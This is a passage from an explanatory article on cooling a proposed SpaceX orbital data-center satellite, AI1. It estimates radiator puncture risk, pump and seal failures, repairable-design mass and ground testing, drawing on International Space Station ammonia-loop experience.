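AI1 can also avoid the part that leaked most in loop B. The station has hundreds of joints, and many are connectors that astronauts can open to replace equipment. A satellite that nobody will service can use welded pipes instead, except where the liquid must cross a hinge between panels.

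### How much does Starlink prove?

Musk argues that the Starlink fleet proves SpaceX can reject heat in space, and his argument is strongest on manufacturing. SpaceX has more than 10,000 satellites and has seen how its coatings and mechanisms age on many of them. If a batch of AI1 satellites has a faulty pump, SpaceX can correct the fault in the next batch, as it can with Starlink. NASA had only a few of each part and could not easily replace a radiator.

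Each Starlink satellite produces much less heat than AI1 would. The earlier estimate of 24 to 40 kilowatts for a V2 mini applies only in full sunlight. The satellite spends up to 36 minutes of each 96-minute orbit in shadow, and with that much shadow it can use at most 15 to 25 kilowatts on average. AI1's computer alone would use five to eight times as much. Starlink also transmits some of its power as radio signals, while almost all of AI1's would become heat.

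SpaceX does not appear to have published how heat moves through a Starlink satellite or whether the satellite uses a pump. If heat pipes or metal plates carry the heat to fixed radiators, the fleet provides no evidence about pumps, liquid-filled hinges or leaks. SpaceX has used pumped coolant on its Dragon capsules, but their radiators are fixed to the body and carry far less heat than AI1's would. The company has experience with liquid loops and with large structures that unfold, but apparently not with sending 120 kilowatts of heat through such structures.

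### Threats over a five-year life

**Punctures.** No debris or micrometeoroid has yet caused a leak in the station's US ammonia loops, although Rodriguez and Morton report impact marks on all the radiators. The six main radiators have been exposed to space for almost 19 years, or nearly 9,000 square-meter-years. AI1's 110 square meters would accumulate 550 square-meter-years in five years, about a sixteenth as much. If conditions were the same, the station's record would put the five-year risk of such a leak below about 17% per AI1 satellite, with 95% confidence.

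The true risk could be much lower. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev's August 2026 study, assumes that one in 1,000 panels, each 20 to 30 square meters, fails or is punctured each year. At that rate, AI1 would have about a 2% chance of a puncture in five years. The station would be expected to have had about 0.4 punctures so far, which is consistent with its having had none.

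But AI1 would fly about 200 kilometers higher than the station, where debris is denser and stays up longer. The station's tubes also sit inside aluminum housings that help stop small particles, and its panels weigh about three times the 5 kilograms per square meter assumed earlier for AI1. Even a 2% risk would mean about 20 leaking radiators among 1,000 satellites, so each satellite needs valves that can contain a leak.

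On the International Space Station, loop A's first pump failed after less than four years, while loop B's has run for about 20, well beyond the manufacturer's rated life of 13. The two main cooling loops have had two pump unit failures in about 39 years of combined operation, counting a valve failure in 2013. That is about one every 20 years, close to Turyshev's assumption of one every 25 years for each pump.

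At Turyshev's rate, a pump has an 18% chance of failing within five years. If either of two pumps could cool the whole satellite, the chance of losing both would be about 3%. This assumes the pumps fail independently, but failures from the bearing problem would not have been independent, because every pump of that design had the same lubricant jet.

**Heating and cooling.** A station radiator passes from sunlight to shadow about 28,000 times in five years. AI1's dawn-dusk orbit would reduce that to about 7,000 eclipses. Each change of temperature makes joined materials expand or shrink by different amounts, which gradually cracks solder and loosens seals. Turyshev uses the Coffin-Manson relation for this kind of damage:

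strain per cycle ∝ (number of cycles to failure)^c

For many metals, the fatigue exponent c is around −0.5, so halving the strain allows about four times as many cycles before failure. If the computer paused in the dark to save battery mass, the radiator's temperature would swing by up to 70 degrees in each eclipse, which would shorten the life of these joints.

**Leaking seals.** Cowan and colleagues report that a normally tight loop on the station loses roughly 0.2 to 0.7 kilograms of ammonia a year. The station can replace this from tanks that held about 290 kilograms per loop at launch. If AI1 had two loops with 50 kilograms of coolant each, a leak of 46 kilograms a year would empty one loop in 13 months, and the pump would probably stop much earlier. Turyshev would allow a repairable loop to lose about 0.3 kilograms a year, near the low end of the station's normal range.

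The darkening of coatings with age matters little while AI1's panels stay edge-on to the Sun. But if a satellite lost control of its orientation, sunlight could fall on the darkened panels, which would absorb more of it than new ones would.

### Spare area

The station has survived these failures partly because its radiators were much larger than it needed at first. Loop A could run at about half its capability for more than 16 years and still handle its heat. This spare capacity disappeared as the crew installed more experiments. Before the refill in January 2025, losing one loop could have forced controllers to shut down up to 80% of the experiments, possibly for months.

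AI1 appears to have much less reserve. The earlier estimates put its continuous capacity at 113 to 130 kilowatts, compared with an average load of 120 kilowatts. If SpaceX divided the radiator into ten sections and one failed, the capacity would fall to between 102 and 117 kilowatts. The computer would then have to run a little slower, which is easier to accept than a loss of cooling on a station with people aboard.

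Turyshev gives a formula for how finely to divide a radiator:

best number of panels = √(value of lost capacity × puncture rate × area × repair time ÷ mass of fittings per panel)

The formula uses the puncture rate per square meter and expresses the value of lost capacity as an equivalent mass. If nobody repairs the satellite, a damaged panel stays out of service for the rest of the mission, which averages 2.5 years in a five-year life. That is five times the six months Turyshev allows for new parts to arrive from Earth. By the formula, a satellite without repairs should have about 2.2 times as many panels as one that waits six months for each repair.

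### What a repairable radiator costs

Turyshev's reference design is a group of 100-kilowatt satellites maintained by robots. Each has at least four separate coolant loops and about ten replaceable radiator panels. The valves, self-sealing couplings, bypass pipes and small reserve tanks add 1 to 3 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, or 120 to 360 kilograms for a computer of AI1's size. The radiator itself would be about 550 kilograms by the earlier estimate. Robots, tools and replaceable frames for the electronics bring the added mass to 3 to 7.5 kilograms per kilowatt, excluding spare parts.

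The extra fittings also make the liquid harder to pump. By the earlier estimate, a 120-kilowatt loop needs about 1.2 kilowatts of pumping power. Even if the fittings doubled the resistance, they would add only 1% to the satellite's power use, so their mass matters more.

Large liquid-cooled radiators also add new ways to fail. The table scales Turyshev's numbers for a 1-megawatt group to 120 kilowatts. Its failure rates are planning assumptions, not flight data.

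| Part | Number | Expected failures in five years | Robot time per replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | about 5 | 1.0 | 4 to 8 hours |
| Valves and thermal controllers | 36 | 1.1 | 2 to 5 hours |
| Radiator panels | 12 | 0.06 | 8 to 20 hours |

Valves and controllers would fail about 18 times as often as radiator panels. They are still worth having, because a stuck valve may disable one section, while an uncontained leak can drain a loop. But simply adding more valves and controllers won't make a radiator more reliable.

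SpaceX could instead replace whole satellites. Turyshev considers this acceptable for early demonstrations but too wasteful beyond a few megawatts, because replacing 50 tons of satellites per megawatt every four years means launching 12.5 tons per megawatt each year. If AI1 has its claimed mass of 14 kilograms per kilowatt, replacing the satellites every five years would take only 2.8 tons per megawatt each year, less than the 5.3 to 9 tons of parts and supplies that Turyshev expects a repairable group of satellites to need. At 35 kilograms per kilowatt, the middle estimate for AI1's mass, replacement would take 7 tons, and neither approach would have a clear advantage.

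### What a vacuum chamber can prove

A vacuum chamber with cold walls can show how much heat a radiator rejects at a given temperature, how evenly the heat spreads and whether the coolant freezes. Engineers tested a space station radiator panel this way in the 1990s. *Thermal/Vacuum Testing of an International Space Station Active Thermal Control System Radiator* (1996) reports that the panel's surroundings in orbit could fall to −102.8°C and stay below the freezing point of its ammonia coolant, −77.7°C, for 30 minutes per orbit.

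AI1's radiator should fit in the largest vacuum chambers, such as NASA's in Ohio, which is about 30 meters wide and 37 meters high. The complete satellite, at 70 meters, would be too wide. SpaceX could replace the computer with electric heaters and measure the coolant temperatures at 120 and 150 kilowatts before launch. It could also simulate all 7,000 eclipses, which would take about 15 months at the speed of the real orbit.

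Testing one radiator does not prove that others of the same design are sound. The station's test radiator went through harsher conditions than the flight radiators and showed no damage, yet a panel in orbit failed. According to Rodriguez and Morton, helium tests on all of the nearly 5 miles of tubing could have found the suspected flaw. NASA had not required them because such a small leak would have been far below the limit for the whole system. SpaceX would have to run these tests on every satellite, though mass production makes them easier to automate.

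Gravity can also hide faults in ground tests. In tests of the station's pump, the rotor's weight pressed it steadily against one side of the bearings and masked the smaller forces that later wore them out in orbit. Bruckner and Manco recommend testing pumps with the shaft vertical, which takes the weight off the side bearings. Large folding panels are harder to test because the supports that hold them up on the ground may change how the hinges move.

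NASA never tested the station's complete cooling system in its final arrangement before switching it on in orbit. Engineers had run a whole loop on the ground, but without a rotating radiator. A first AI1 flight could test the unfolding, the liquid-filled hinges and the radiator's real view of the Earth and the solar arrays within days. But a slow leak like the one in loop B could take years to appear, and by then SpaceX might have launched thousands of satellites with the same seals.
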